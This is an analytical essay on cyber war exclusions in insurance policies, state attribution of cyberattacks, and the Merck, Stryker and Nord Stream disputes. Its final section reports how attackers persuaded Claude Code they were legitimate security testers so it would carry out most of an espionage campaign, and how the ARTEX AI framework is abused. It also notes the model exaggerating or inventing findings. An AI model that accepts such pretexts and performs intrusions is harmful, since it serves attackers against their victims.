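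Chubb's cyber policy, which the Lloyd's Market Association classifies as Type 5, does without the test of significant impairment. Type 5 clauses depend instead on whether a state responded to the attack with force and whether the attack had a broad effect on infrastructure, which is usually addressed in a separate exclusion. The test of force is easier to apply than a word like "major", because anyone can see whether a government has launched missiles. But it makes a company's cover depend partly on how a government responds, which may have little to do with the size of the insurance losses.

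Other insurers kept the structure of LMA5567A but narrowed what it excludes. Three of AIG's wordings and one of Zurich's do not treat a state as impacted if the cyber operation hits only the policyholder. AIG also has two otherwise similar clauses, one with the exception for computers outside the impacted state and one without it. A large buyer with a good broker may therefore be able to choose which losses stay insured, a choice that a small firm may never learn about.

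### NotPetya under the new clause

The LMA wrote these clauses for cyber policies, so they would not have decided Merck's case, which concerned property policies. Suppose instead that an American manufacturer had a standalone cyber policy containing LMA5567A in June 2017, and that NotPetya reached the company through a server in Ukraine. Suppose also that the insurer could prove Russia was responsible, which was the White House's conclusion according to United Policyholders' *Court ruled insurers could not rely on exclusion*. The malware disabled computers and encrypted their data, so it would count as a cyber operation without any dispute over dictionary definitions.

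The exclusion's impacted state provision would not help the insurer much. NotPetya struck banks, power companies and government offices in Ukraine, which probably became an impacted state. The manufacturer would lose its cover for the computers in its Ukrainian office. But under the exception, its computers in the United States would stay covered unless the insurer could show that the United States was also an impacted state. Shutdowns at several large companies, however expensive, would be unlikely to make it one.

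The wartime cyber limb could reverse this result. There was fighting in eastern Ukraine in 2017, and the definition of war includes rebellion as well as conflict between states, so the insurer could probably show that there was a war. It would then have to show that NotPetya was part of it. According to Kennedys' *What is Hostile or Warlike?*, Merck's insurers made a similar argument when they called the malware an instrument of Russia's "ongoing hostilities against Ukraine". The law firm K&L Gates also wrote that the attack "arose out of the ongoing conflict between Russia and Ukraine", even though its article presented the Merck ruling as useful to policyholders (*After Important Cyber Insurance Victory for Policyholders* (2023)).

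The manufacturer would answer that an attack can arise out of a conflict without being part of the war. It would point to the civilian targets, the spread to Russia itself and the lack of any known connection with events on the battlefield. The insurer's case would be reasonable but hard to prove. If the insurer succeeded, the manufacturer would recover nothing for computers in Ohio or anywhere else, because the exception does not apply to cyberattacks that are part of a war. Under LMA5564A, the manufacturer would recover nothing once the insurer had proved Russia's role. Under a Type 4 clause, it would keep its American cover even if NotPetya had been an act of war.

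United Policyholders also reports that, after the Merck appeal in 2023, a cyber insurance expert said an equivalent attack would probably still trigger many payouts. That view fits the impacted state limb. But Russia began a full invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and an insurer would find it much easier to link Russian malware aimed at Ukrainian businesses to that invasion than to the fighting of 2017.

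The clause also fits its purpose poorly. Lloyd's wants to limit losses from attacks that hit many policies at once. Most of the insured companies that NotPetya hurt were probably outside Ukraine, and they would keep their cover under a Type 3 clause if the attack was not part of a war. Insurers would then avoid a few local losses but still pay for the worldwide ones. Only the part of the clause on wartime cyberattacks, together with the ban on Type 4, does much to limit the accumulated losses.

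### The attack on Stryker

On 11 March 2026, during an open war, hackers attacked Stryker, a medical technology company in Michigan with 56,000 employees in 61 countries and a $450 million contract with the US Department of Defense. They used Intune, a Microsoft tool for managing devices remotely, to erase more than 200,000 of the company's computers and phones in the United States, Ireland, India and elsewhere, according to The Record's *FBI takes down leak sites tied to Iran's Ministry of Intelligence*. They demanded no ransom.

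The attack interrupted order processing, manufacturing and shipping. In *Customer Updates* (2026), Stryker told hospitals that its products were safe because the attack had affected only its internal Microsoft systems, but that some surgeries needing personalized implants had been rescheduled because of shipping delays. By 9 April Stryker had told investors that its factories were fully operational, MassDevice reported. The company said the effect on its first quarter was material, but it did not expect a material effect on its full-year forecast.

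Stryker's *Form 10-Q* (2026) gives some idea of the attack's cost. Higher manufacturing and supply chain costs, which Stryker attributed mainly to production that stood idle after the attack, cut its gross margin by two percentage points, or about $120 million on quarterly sales of $6.02 billion. The figure excludes some costs, such as the investigation, and the company's profit still rose.

A group called Handala claimed responsibility on its website. On 19 March the US Justice Department announced that it had seized the site and said that Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security controlled it. How far this helps to prove that Iran carried out the attack is a question of attribution. If an insurer could prove that Iran did, LMA5564A would exclude the whole loss, while LMA5567A would leave two more issues to decide.

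### Was the attack part of a war?

The conflict between the United States and Iran began on 28 February 2026 and involved air strikes by the United States and Israel. It easily meets LMA5567A's definition of war, whether or not either government declared war. The dispute would be about the connection between the war and the attack.

An insurer would say that the attack was obviously connected to the war. One of the warring states attacked a company based in the other on the eleventh day after the war began. The target had a large defence contract, and the attackers destroyed data without trying to make money. *Iran-linked cyberattack sparks policy debate* reports that the risk analysis firm Moody's called it Iran's first confirmed attack since the war began and suggested that cyber activity "may now supplement or replace" retaliation by physical force. The insurer would argue that if cyberattacks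 can replace missiles, they are just as much a part of the war.

A policyholder would reply that an attack during a war is not necessarily part of it. Handala gave "ongoing cyber assaults" on Iran and its allies as a reason for the attack, according to the Justice Department, and hacking alone is not war under the clause. Iranian state hackers and allied groups had been disrupting American networks since at least early 2025, as Araullo notes, so they might have attacked Stryker even without a war. The ministry that the Justice Department blames is an intelligence service, and wiping office laptops gave Iran's armed forces no obvious advantage. The drafters also wrote "as part of a war" rather than "during a war" or "in connection with a war".

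The insurer probably has the better argument. Attacking an enemy state's companies in wartime to make the enemy suffer is an old method of war, and the LMA definition does not require the cyber operation to help soldiers. A group's own account of its motives is also weak evidence, particularly if an intelligence ministry wrote it. But the insurer has the burden of proof, and a court that reads exclusions narrowly could require some evidence of coordination with the military campaign. The insurer would no doubt also argue, under the war limb, that the loss arose "indirectly" from war, which raises a separate causation problem.

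If the attack was part of the war, a company in Stryker's position would lose cover for its devices in Ireland and India as well as those in Michigan. A Type 4 clause would have preserved cover for the Irish and Indian devices, at least if it treated neither country as a party to the war.

### Was any state impacted?

If the attack was not part of the war, the insurer would have to rely on the impacted state limb. LMA5567A names health care as an essential service, and the insurer's best evidence would come from a court filing in which US prosecutors said the attack had "a direct impact on emergency medical services and hospitals within Maryland". Some hospitals cut their connections to Stryker as a precaution. Clinicians had to rely on radio and verbal descriptions, and the prosecutors wrote that in some cases the disruption had "interfered with the delivery of emergency medical care".

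Even so, the insurer would probably fail. The prosecutors described interference in some cases in one US state, but the clause requires a major detrimental impact on the functioning of the whole country. Stryker's products kept working, and it restored its factories within a month. There is no report that the attack weakened American defence, despite the company's military contract. Moody's judged that even a very severe attack on one company would probably fall short of the systemic harm that most exclusions are meant for.

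The wordings that protect a policyholder who is the only victim might offer less certain cover. In the LMA's summary, they apply when the cyber operation "solely impacts" the insured. An insurer could quote the prosecutors to show that the hospitals were victims too. The policyholder would still win if the harm to the hospitals was not major, but it could not rely on the simpler argument that nobody else was hurt.

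No insurer or court is likely to settle these points in Stryker's case. The company "does not appear to have a cyber insurance policy", according to Haynes Boone's *Repko in Healthcare Info Security* (2026). Kate Repko, counsel at the law firm, suggested there that property, general liability or directors' and officers' policies might provide cover instead. Those policies may contain quite different war exclusions. No outcome of any such claim has been reported, and Stryker may have absorbed the loss itself.

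### Small attacks that add up

Moody's raised the harder question of how the clause applies to a coordinated campaign of smaller attacks on many companies, when no single attack would impair a country. The clause refers to "a cyber operation", in the singular. A policyholder could argue that each break-in is a separate operation and that the insurer must identify one that harmed a state. An insurer could answer that a cyber operation is any "use of a computer system" by a state to disrupt another, which is broad enough to cover a whole campaign under one command.

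Attacks on US water systems in the summer of 2026 came close to raising the issue. *Water utility attacks revive cyber insurance's war exclusion debate* (Snape, 2026) reported that hackers had interfered with systems in at least seven states, including more than 30 community systems in Minnesota and nine in Michigan. Federal authorities were investigating whether Iranian hackers were responsible but had not reached a definite conclusion. Utilities are an essential service under LMA5567A. But several utilities switched to manual operation, and officials said the drinking water was safe, so it would be hard to call the impact major even if all the attacks counted as one operation.

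It is also unclear whether an attack has a "major detrimental impact" if manual controls keep the water running, because the clause defines neither "major" nor "detrimental". If the test is the harm that actually happened, the same malware could leave policyholders insured in a country with good backup systems and uninsured in one without them. Simmons & Simmons asks how long an impairment has to last, and whether the exclusion would still apply if a state restored its security quickly. The firm thinks attacks on infrastructure or international payment systems would qualify, and that stopping a country from functioning is a high threshold. The LMA's wording may be slightly easier for insurers to meet, because a service failure can badly harm a state's functioning without stopping it.

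No one is assigned to decide whether a state was impacted. The clause suggests the parties may consider a government's official statement about who was responsible, but it gives no similar guidance on how much harm was done. Governments also have their own reasons to emphasize the harm, as when prosecutors want a judge to approve a seizure, or to play it down, as when ministers want to prevent panic.

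### What the critics say

Lloyd's said in 2022 that robust wordings would give the parties clarity, allow insurers to price the risk properly and reduce disputes. Today's General Counsel reported that some observers expected more disputes, because it is so difficult to establish that a state backed an attack. Both may be partly right. The new clauses settle the question that Merck's insurers lost on, which was whether a state cyberattack is the kind of event the exclusion applies to. But the parties can now dispute the meaning of "part of" and "major", and the attacker's identity matters in cases where older wording might have made it irrelevant.

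Vincent Vitkowsky, a partner at the law firm Gfeller Laurie, defended an earlier version of the LMA clauses in Claims Journal (2022). He conceded that they were "not perfect" and left room for argument about some terms, but called them a "well-reasoned, serious attempt to reduce some of the uncertainties". That seems fair compared with the wording in the Merck policies, which did not mention computers.

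Some syndicates objected for commercial reasons. Y5381 "generated controversy", according to DAC Beachcroft's *State-backed cyber-attack exclusions* (2024), because competitors outside Lloyd's did not have to follow the same rules. Simmons & Simmons says that many cyber policies outside Lloyd's still use wording identical or close to NMA464, a war exclusion older than the Second World War. Insurers using such wording could face the Merck argument again, although the firm thinks an English court might well reach a different conclusion from New Jersey's.

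Buyers complain that the exclusions vary too much. The insurance broker Marsh negotiated an agreed wording with Munich Re over its clients' concerns, and other brokers have written their own. A large company that buys its cover in layers can therefore have several clauses that apply to the same attack. According to Araullo, Marsh has warned that some clients have five or more different war exclusions in one program. One insurer might have to pay because its clause contains an exception for computers abroad, while the insurer in the next layer refuses the same loss because its clause has no such exception.

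The LMA certifies that the clauses meet Lloyd's requirements, but its page on the cyber war clauses states that it does not advise whether any of them "will be effective as an exclusion". Whether a clause is effective depends on the governing law and on who decides the dispute, and as of March 2026 Simmons & Simmons still described the cyber wordings as largely untested.

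## Proving which state was behind an attack

An insurer that relies on one of the new cyber clauses has to find out which people and machines carried out the attack, and then show that a state directed or controlled those people. In a civil court, it has to prove that this is more likely true than not, a standard that English lawyers call the balance of probabilities and American lawyers call the preponderance of the evidence. This standard is much lower than the criminal one, but a court applies it only to the evidence that the parties put forward, so an intelligence agency may be sure which state was responsible while the insurer has no way to prove it.

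The attack on Stryker shows that evidence for one of these steps may not prove another. The Justice Department's statement about Handala's website connects Iran's intelligence ministry to the publicity for the attack. An insurer would still have to connect the ministry to whoever sent the commands that erased the devices, probably without the FBI's files.

### The attribution paragraph

The Lloyd's Market Association's LMA5567A includes a paragraph on attributing a cyber operation to a state. Under that paragraph, the insurer's burden of proof "shall remain unchanged", and the insurer and policyholder agree to consider "such objectively reasonable evidence that is available to them". This may include an official finding by the government of the country where the affected computer is located. An insurer can therefore rely on a forensic report when no government has named anyone, and a policyholder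 can dispute a government's finding.

The phrase "objectively reasonable" is odd because it normally describes a belief or an inference, not evidence. An insurer might argue that it needs only a reasonable view that a state was responsible, even if the evidence is evenly balanced. The sentence about the burden of proof counts against that reading, although the burden is different from the standard of proof, which is how convincing the proof has to be. The paragraph also binds the two parties but not a judge. It probably works best as guidance for negotiating a claim, with the ordinary rules of evidence applying if the negotiation fails.

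It is also unclear which government's finding matters when one attack hits computers in many countries. An American finding about the attack on Stryker would surely be relevant to the company's devices in Ireland, since the paragraph doesn't limit what the parties may consider. But a policyholder could point out that the Irish government had named nobody.

An earlier version, the Lloyd's Market Association's *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4*, dated 25 November 2021, was much better for insurers. It made the view of the government of the country where the affected computer was located, including its intelligence services, the "primary but not exclusive factor" in attribution. Until that government reached a view, the insurer could rely on a reasonable inference that another state was responsible, and "no loss shall be paid". If the government took an unreasonable time, stayed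 silent or said it could not tell, the insurer had to prove attribution with other evidence. The insurer formally had the burden of proof throughout, but it could withhold payment for an indefinite period based on an inference.

The identity of the state also mattered more under the 2021 version, because one exclusion applied only to retaliatory cyber operations between seven listed states: China, France, Germany, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The 2023 version dropped the list and the rule about withholding payment. It requires only that "a state" was responsible, and the insurer does not have to say which.

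The Lloyd's Market Association also publishes a "B" version, LMA5567B, which has the same exclusions but no attribution paragraph. The omission probably makes little difference to the burden of proof, which the general law already puts on the insurer. The policyholder loses written confirmation of that rule, but the insurer can no longer quote the paragraph to give a government's statement more weight. A clause that omits attribution seems to meet Lloyd's requirement of a robust basis for it only if the ordinary rules of evidence count as one, and they may be the best basis available.

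Munich Re's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion* refers the parties to a different government, that of the impacted state. If an attack is part of a war but does no major harm to any country, there may be no impacted state. If there is one, its government may be a party to the conflict. After NotPetya, that government would presumably have been Ukraine's, which had a strong reason to blame Russia whether or not Russia was responsible.

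### Whose acts count as a state's

States use contractors, volunteers and criminals, as well as their own officers, to carry out cyberattacks. LMA5567A applies to the use of a computer "by, at the direction of, or under the control of a state", which is close to the language of international law. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed a set of articles on when a state is responsible for a wrongful act. Under these articles, a state's acts include those of its own organs, such as its army, and those of private people who were in fact following its instructions or acting under its direction or control.

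International judges have disagreed about how much control that requires. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the contras, who were fighting Nicaragua's government. The court still refused to hold the United States responsible for the contras' violations of the laws of war, because nobody had proved that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in question. In 1999 the appeals chamber of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted a looser test, "overall control", for organized military groups. The International Court of Justice kept to its stricter test in 2007.

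No court appears to have decided which test applies to an insurance clause like LMA5567A. A policyholder would argue that the drafters borrowed a phrase with a settled and strict meaning. An insurer would answer that the strict test protects states from liability to each other for the acts of people they do not command, and that a dispute over an insurance claim does not decide any state's liability. The insurer's point seems right, and English judges have been reluctant to let international law determine what an insurance contract means. But if an American court found "control" ambiguous, it would probably choose the stricter test because that preserves cover.

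The choice of test matters in intermediate cases. If a ministry pays a company to break into a list of named targets, the company acts at its direction under any test. If a government merely declines to arrest hackers who attack foreigners, it does not control them. But if an intelligence service gives a gang money and malware, suggests an industry to attack and leaves the gang to choose the victims, the arrangement looks more like US support for the contras, and an insurer would need the looser test to win.

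LMA5567A is also narrower than international law in one respect. Under international law, a state can become responsible for a private act by acknowledging and adopting it afterwards. The clause has no equivalent, so an attack that a government did not order does not become a cyber operation because the government celebrates it. The 2021 version covered acts "on behalf of a state", a phrase an insurer might have stretched to include patriotic volunteers.

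### The Nord Stream ruling

An English court showed in July 2026 that an insurer can sometimes win without answering any of these questions. On 26 September 2022, explosions ruptured three of the four Nord Stream pipelines, which run under the Baltic Sea from Russia to Germany. Nord Stream AG, a Swiss company majority-owned by a subsidiary of the Russian gas company Gazprom, operated two of the four pipelines and sued its insurers for €580 million, according to de Paoli's *Insurers Avoid €580 Million Hit From Nord Stream Pipeline Blasts* (2026). Dame Clare Moulder dismissed the whole claim in *Nord Stream AG v Lloyd's Insurance Company S.A* (2026) after a six-week trial in London.

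The company had all risks policies for offshore property. One clause excluded damage "directly or indirectly occasioned by, happening through, or in consequence of war" and damage to property "by or under the order of any government". The wording is almost the same as NMA464, the old war exclusion that still appears in many cyber policies outside Lloyd's. Both sides agreed that the insurers had the burden of proof and that the fighting between Russia and Ukraine since February 2022 was a war.

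Nord Stream and its insurers each called an expert in geopolitics, and the two experts disagreed about who blew up the pipelines. Both accepted that only Russia, Ukraine and the United States could have been involved, and that Ukrainians might have acted without their government. Timothy Less, Nord Stream's expert, thought that somebody from Ukraine was the most likely culprit but would not say that this was more likely than not. Dominick Donald, the insurers' expert, thought the answer depended on when the planning began. He considered Russia the most likely culprit if it began after 20 July 2022, and Ukraine and the United States more likely if it began between February and April. All three governments have denied responsibility. If the insurers had needed to prove which state was responsible, they would probably have lost on this evidence.

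Moulder did not require them to. She took each suspect in turn, assumed that it had carried out the attack, and asked whether the war would have been a cause:

- Ukraine would have wanted to strike back at Russia and cut off the gas revenue that helped to pay for the invasion. It also no longer had to fear provoking one.
- Ukrainians acting without their government would have had the same motives.
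- Russia had no reason to attack its own pipelines before the war. Afterwards it might have wanted to punish Germany for supporting Ukraine, or to frighten it into stopping.
- The United States had long opposed the pipelines, but before the invasion an attack would have risked provoking Russia. Afterwards it could have served as a warning about continuing the war.

The exclusion applied in every scenario, so the judge made no finding about which one had happened. Both sides had accepted that she could decide the case this way.

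The broad wording made the result much easier to reach, because the war only had to be a "noticeable" contributing factor in the damage, not the main cause. A war that was "merely an item of history" would not have qualified. Nord Stream argued that the pipelines were civilian property, far from the fighting, and that destroying them did nothing for either army. The judge thought none of this broke the connection between the war and the damage. Similar points had helped to defeat Merck's insurers, but the New Jersey exclusion required "hostile or warlike action", so the two courts were interpreting different words.

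The judge also considered the part of the exclusion about governments, in case she was wrong about war. She held that damage "by" a government includes damage by its army, and by soldiers unless they are acting entirely on their own account. Newspaper reports agreed that the head of Ukraine's armed forces had approved or overseen an operation, although some added that the president had not been told or had ordered him to stop. The judge noted that these reports were hearsay but gave weight to their agreement. She thought that if Ukrainians had caused the damage, the army's leadership had probably approved it, which would be enough for the exclusion to apply. International law would lead to a similar result, because a state is generally responsible for its officers even when they disobey orders.

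### Proof by elimination

The trial also dealt with a dent in one of the pipelines, and this part of the judgment is more informative about the standard of proof. The insurers said that an explosive charge had caused the dent. Nord Stream said that the cause was unknown and relied on a 1985 House of Lords decision about the Popi M, a ship that sank in deep water. The shipowners had blamed a collision with a submarine, and the insurers had blamed wear and tear. The trial judge thought the submarine extremely improbable but the alternative even less likely, so he found for the owners. The Lords reversed him, holding that a judge does not have to choose the least unlikely explanation and may simply rule that the side with the burden has failed to prove its case.

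Moulder accepted that rule but distinguished the facts. Nord Stream's own expert had conceded that a dropped anchor was an extremely unlikely cause, and no other rival explanation remained. An explosion was quite plausible, since explosives had ruptured the neighboring line about 90 metres away. She could therefore ask whether an explosion was more likely than not the cause, and she found that it was.

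An insurer could try to prove attribution in the same way, by ruling out every suspect except one state. To succeed, it would need a complete list of suspects, and the remaining one would have to be plausible in itself. If every suspect is unlikely and the evidence against each is thin, the insurer has not proved that the least unlikely one was responsible.

### Using the same reasoning for a cyberattack

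The law firm Wikborg Rein (2026) called the Nord Stream ruling "a novel approach", while HFW's *Court dismisses Nord Stream pipeline insurance claim* described the outcome as "ultimately unsurprising in many respects". Both views have some merit. The American judge in the 1970 case about a flare near Saigon also applied a war exclusion without identifying the pilot, but that case arose in an active war zone, whereas Nord Stream's insurers won a case about sabotage in the Baltic that no one had admitted.

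Insurers will find this harder to repeat with cyberattacks, because criminals are nearly always among the suspects. The experts could agree on a short list of countries because few gangs can place explosives 70 metres under the sea and fewer could hope to profit from it, whereas many gangs can disable a company's computers. If the attacker could realistically have been a criminal seeking money, the war is no longer a cause in every version of events, and the insurer has to prove which version is true.

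The attack on Stryker, though, does not look like an attempt to make money. The likely suspects would be Iran's intelligence ministry, a contractor or sympathizers acting alone, and the war might well have motivated any of them. If a company in that position had a policy with the Nord Stream wording under English law, the insurer could have a strong defense without proving that Iran directed the attack. This defense is probably a bigger concern than the modern clauses for companies that still have the old wording in their cyber policies.

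Under LMA5567A, an insurer that could not prove a state's role might try to rely on the war limb, which does not mention who acted. The policyholder would have a good argument that if the war limb covered every cyberattack prompted by a war, the drafters would have had no reason to write a separate limb for cyber operations that are part of a war. Moulder rejected one of Nord Stream's own readings partly because it would have made some words of the exclusion superfluous.

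Uncertainty about which state was responsible matters less under the impacted state limb. Suppose the evidence suggests a 40 percent chance that Russia carried out an attack, a 25 percent chance that China did and a 35 percent chance that a criminal gang did. The insurer cannot prove that it was Russia, but it may still succeed, because it only has to prove that a state was responsible and there is a 65 percent chance of that. A judge would want evidence behind such figures, and real evidence seldom comes as percentages.

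### Forensic reports

Private investigators usually provide the first evidence. They compare the malware with earlier samples, trace the servers and accounts that the attackers used, and consider who would want to harm the victims. This work is often better at linking one attack to another than at showing who employs the attackers. The courts in the Merck litigation never had to rule on Kroll's report, so the case doesn't show how convincing a judge would find this kind of evidence.

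In these reports, analysts who follow intelligence conventions use "high confidence" to describe the quality of their sources and reasoning, and words such as "likely" to describe probability. A judge needs a probability and the reasons for it, but cannot tell from an assessment made "with moderate confidence" whether it is more likely than not that the state was responsible.

The Nord Stream trial is a useful guide to how an English court would treat expert witnesses on attribution. One of Nord Stream's engineers relied on computer modelling by a specialist at another company. The judge found it difficult to decide how much weight to give the modelling, because the specialist did not testify and she had no information about his qualifications. A court could have the same difficulty with a cyber investigator who relies on another firm's unpublished data about a hacking group. The judge also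 gave Less's evidence reduced weight because she thought he was trying to minimize the connection with the war. An investigator hired by an insurer would likewise have to avoid appearing to slant the evidence.

She was more willing to accept experts using the other side's material. One of the insurers' experts had adopted damage modelling that Nord Stream had commissioned, and she rejected the suggestion that this made him partisan. In a cyber claim, the most detailed evidence is often the victim's incident report and computer logs, and an insurer would benefit from asking for them early. LMA5567A refers only to evidence that is "available" to the parties, and does not expressly require the policyholder to hand anything over.

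### Government statements and indictments

Governments often name the state behind an attack much later than private firms do, and at first with little explanation. The White House blamed the Russian military for NotPetya in February 2018, nearly eight months after the attack, in a short statement that presented no evidence. In October 2020, American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers in an indictment that named them, identified their unit and described how the group worked.

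An English civil court can consider a statement like the White House's even though it is hearsay, but it has to decide how much weight to give it. American federal rules let civil litigants use the factual findings of an official investigation as evidence unless there is reason to distrust them. A press release that describes no investigation may not qualify. Courts also have less reason to defer to the government than in the Hamas rocket case, because who broke into a company's network is an ordinary question of fact that does not involve recognizing a sovereign.

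An indictment contains more detail, but it is still an accusation. Grand juries hear only the prosecution's side and can indict on much less than proof beyond reasonable doubt. The defendants in these cases usually live in countries that will not extradite them, so no trial tests the evidence.

A recent example is the Mabna Institute, an Iranian company founded around 2013. *Iran hacking charges put cyber war exclusions back in focus* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that US prosecutors unsealed charges against 17 of its members in August 2026. The prosecutors accused the group of breaking into 144 American universities, at least 42 companies and five government agencies, and taking more than 31 terabytes of academic data and intellectual property. Investigating and repairing the damage cost the private companies more than $20 million. According to the prosecutors, Mabna did much of this for the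 Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, but some of the stolen academic data also went on sale through two websites inside Iran.

Rosanes argues that LMA5567 would probably cover victims of attacks like these, since thefts from individual companies rarely do major harm to a country. That seems right for the 2023 version too. Under a clause like LMA5564A, which excludes every state cyber operation, the indictment would be much more damaging to a claim. The policyholder's best argument might then be about the websites. If Mabna's members chose some targets for their own profit, the IRGC did not direct those break-ins. Since the indictment describes "many" of the intrusions as work for the IRGC, the insurer would have to show which ones.

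The timing of the charges is a problem for both insurer and policyholder. The campaign ran until at least December 2017, and the new charges came more than eight years later. Prosecutors had first charged nine people connected with Mabna in March 2018, about five years after the company was founded. LMA5567A has no rule for what happens if an insurer pays a claim and a government names a state afterwards. By then the parties have usually settled, and an insurer would have trouble reopening the claim.

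### Evidence that a court cannot see

The best evidence about a state's involvement may be an intercepted message or a human source. An insurer has no right to such material, and governments can generally resist producing it in court on national security grounds. A judge might therefore have a government's conclusion but not its reasons, and the policyholder could not challenge those reasons. This is a good argument against giving official findings the "primary" role they had in the 2021 clause.

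Criminal investigations can cause the same problem, as the Nord Stream litigation showed. Swedish and Danish authorities kept the company away from the damaged pipelines while they inspected them, and have not released the results. German prosecutors gave the company documents from their file, which the English court kept off the public record. Under German law, publishing such documents verbatim too early can be punished with up to a year in prison, so Moulder quoted none of them in her judgment. In December 2025 Germany's Federal Court of Justice had said it was "highly probable" that a Ukrainian suspect and his accomplices acted for a foreign state. But it was ruling on an arrest warrant, not reaching a final verdict, and the English court did not have the evidence behind its statement.

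### Why governments name a state or stay silent

A government may name a state in order to justify sanctions, support an ally, deter further attacks or show voters it is acting. When prosecutors announced the Mabna charges, the US Attorney in Manhattan called cyber operations "a central instrument of national power". An accusation can be a policy tool as well as a finding of fact, which affects when it comes and how firmly officials word it. It can still be true, and a government that makes false accusations risks its credibility.

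Governments have at least as much reason to stay silent, so an insurer that waits for an official finding may never get one. Naming a state can expose a source, upset trade talks or create pressure to retaliate. The suspect may also be a friendly state. Germany was arming Ukraine while its prosecutors investigated a Ukrainian officer on suspicion of blowing up the pipelines, and the German judges referred to "a foreign state" without naming it. Sweden and Denmark closed their own investigations in February 2024 without publicly blaming anyone.

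War exclusions could give governments another incentive not to name the state behind an attack. Naming it could let insurers refuse claims from domestic hospitals and factories, and a government that expects to pay for a rescue would have a reason to keep the insurers liable. There is no public evidence that any government has acted on this incentive, but policy wording that gives official findings more weight would strengthen it.

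### Who carries the loss in the meantime

The burden of proof determines who loses a dispute, but the policyholder usually goes without the money until the dispute ends. LMA5567A dropped the 2021 rule about withholding payment but did not replace it with a duty to pay, so an insurer that suspects a state was behind the attack can still refuse the claim and wait for the policyholder to sue.

Proving which state was behind an attack can take years. Merck reached a final settlement six and a half years after the attack on it, and Nord Stream waited almost four years to learn that it would receive nothing. Identifying the state is only one source of delay. After Russia invaded Ukraine, companies that had leased nearly 150 aircraft to Russian airlines demanded them back without success and claimed on their insurance. There was little doubt about which country the aircraft were in. The main English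 judgment still came only in June 2025, and in March 2026 the Court of Appeal allowed the war risks insurers to appeal, according to 7KBW's *War risks insurers permission to appeal in AerCap Ireland Ltd v AIG*.

English law requires insurers to pay valid claims within a reasonable time, but an insurer with reasonable grounds for disputing a claim does not break that duty merely by disputing it. Many American states allow extra damages against an insurer that refuses to pay in bad faith, though usually not if the claim was fairly debatable. Doubt about who carried out a cyberattack will often be reasonable, so an insurer with an honest but weak case may be able to withhold payment for years with no penalty beyond interest.

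Interest may not make up the difference. Suppose a company loses $60 million and borrows that amount at 8 percent a year, compounded annually, to rebuild. After four years it owes about $81.6 million. If it then wins its case with simple interest at 4 percent, it receives $69.6 million and is still about $12 million short. In the aircraft litigation, the insurers sought to challenge both the rate of interest and the date from which it ran (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Russian aircraft policy claims update on permission to appeal applications*). A company the size of Merck can finance a long dispute, but a regional hospital or a small manufacturer may have to accept a fraction of its claim within months, even if the insurer could never have proved that a state was involved.

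## How AI changes the evidence of who or what caused a loss

AI can give a small criminal group abilities that used to require a government, which makes it harder for an insurer to prove that a state was behind an attack. Insurers whose policies exclude AI losses now also have to show that an AI system caused the loss, often when nobody kept a record of how people used it.

### Why some attacks look like the work of a state

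Investigators look for features that are more common in attacks by states than in attacks by criminals. Skill is one, because finding an unknown flaw in widely used software could take experts months, and few gangs could afford that. Scale is another, since breaking into dozens of well-defended organizations at once required a large staff. Spelling mistakes, programmers' notes in the code and the hours the attackers work can point to a country. If a new attack uses custom malware that only one group has used before, that group is the obvious suspect.

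These signs have never been proof, because attackers can plant them. US prosecutors charged Russian officers over NotPetya and also accused them of attacking the 2018 Winter Olympics with malware that imitated a North Korean group's code.

A sign of state involvement is useful only if it is much more common in state attacks than in others. Suppose that states carry out 20 of every 100 attacks of a given type, and that 90 percent of the state attacks and 10 percent of the others are highly sophisticated. There would be 18 sophisticated attacks by states and 8 by others, so a sophisticated attack would have a 69 percent chance of coming from a state. An insurer with no other evidence might narrowly meet the civil standard of proof. If AI then raised the sophisticated share of the other attacks to 45 percent, there would be 36 sophisticated attacks by others and still 18 by states, and the chance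 that a state was responsible would fall to one in three. These figures are invented, but they show how a forensic report that could prove an insurer's case one year might not be enough a few years later.

### The campaign that Anthropic attributed to China

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organizations. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a handful. AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets, persuaded the model that they worked for genuine security firms, and approved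 the main steps.

Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group for the operation, with "high confidence" according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). The company called the operation well resourced and professionally coordinated, but did not explain how it had connected the group to the Chinese government. An insurer that cited this conclusion in court would have to find supporting evidence elsewhere.

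Other details in Anthropic's account make the usual signs of who carried out an attack look less reliable. The attackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source penetration testing tools, which security staff use to test their own defenses, so there was little custom malware to match with earlier attacks. They reached a scale that Anthropic associated with states while doing little of the work themselves, and Anthropic warned that groups with less experience and money might now be able to do the same. The model also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, so the attackers had to check its work. The need for checking probably gave skilled teams an advantage in 2025, but models have improved a great deal since.

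States can also use these methods to look like other attackers. Testimony to the House Homeland Security Committee in June 2026 described a suspected China-linked attacker that used AI agents and open-source tools against Asian technology firms. When a state stops using custom malware, investigators lose one of the features they used to identify it.

### A tool that spies and thieves share

In July 2026 a Chinese developer released ARTEX, a free framework that directs an AI model of the user's choice through a penetration test. Hackers were using it by August. The developer withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies still circulate. By early November researchers had found more than 1,600 of its control panels exposed on the internet. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert dated 13 November, warned that ARTEX lets people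 "with minimal technical expertise" attack many complex targets at once.

Both spies and thieves use ARTEX. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) named six groups that had abused it. One of them, Storm-3358, is financially motivated, according to Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026). Microsoft considers another, Storm-0940, to be aligned with the Chinese government. Traces of ARTEX in a victim's logs therefore do little to show whether a state was responsible. The use of a Chinese AI model is also weak evidence of the user's nationality, because the FBI found that attackers running ARTEX mostly choose Chinese models, which are cheap and have few visible restrictions.

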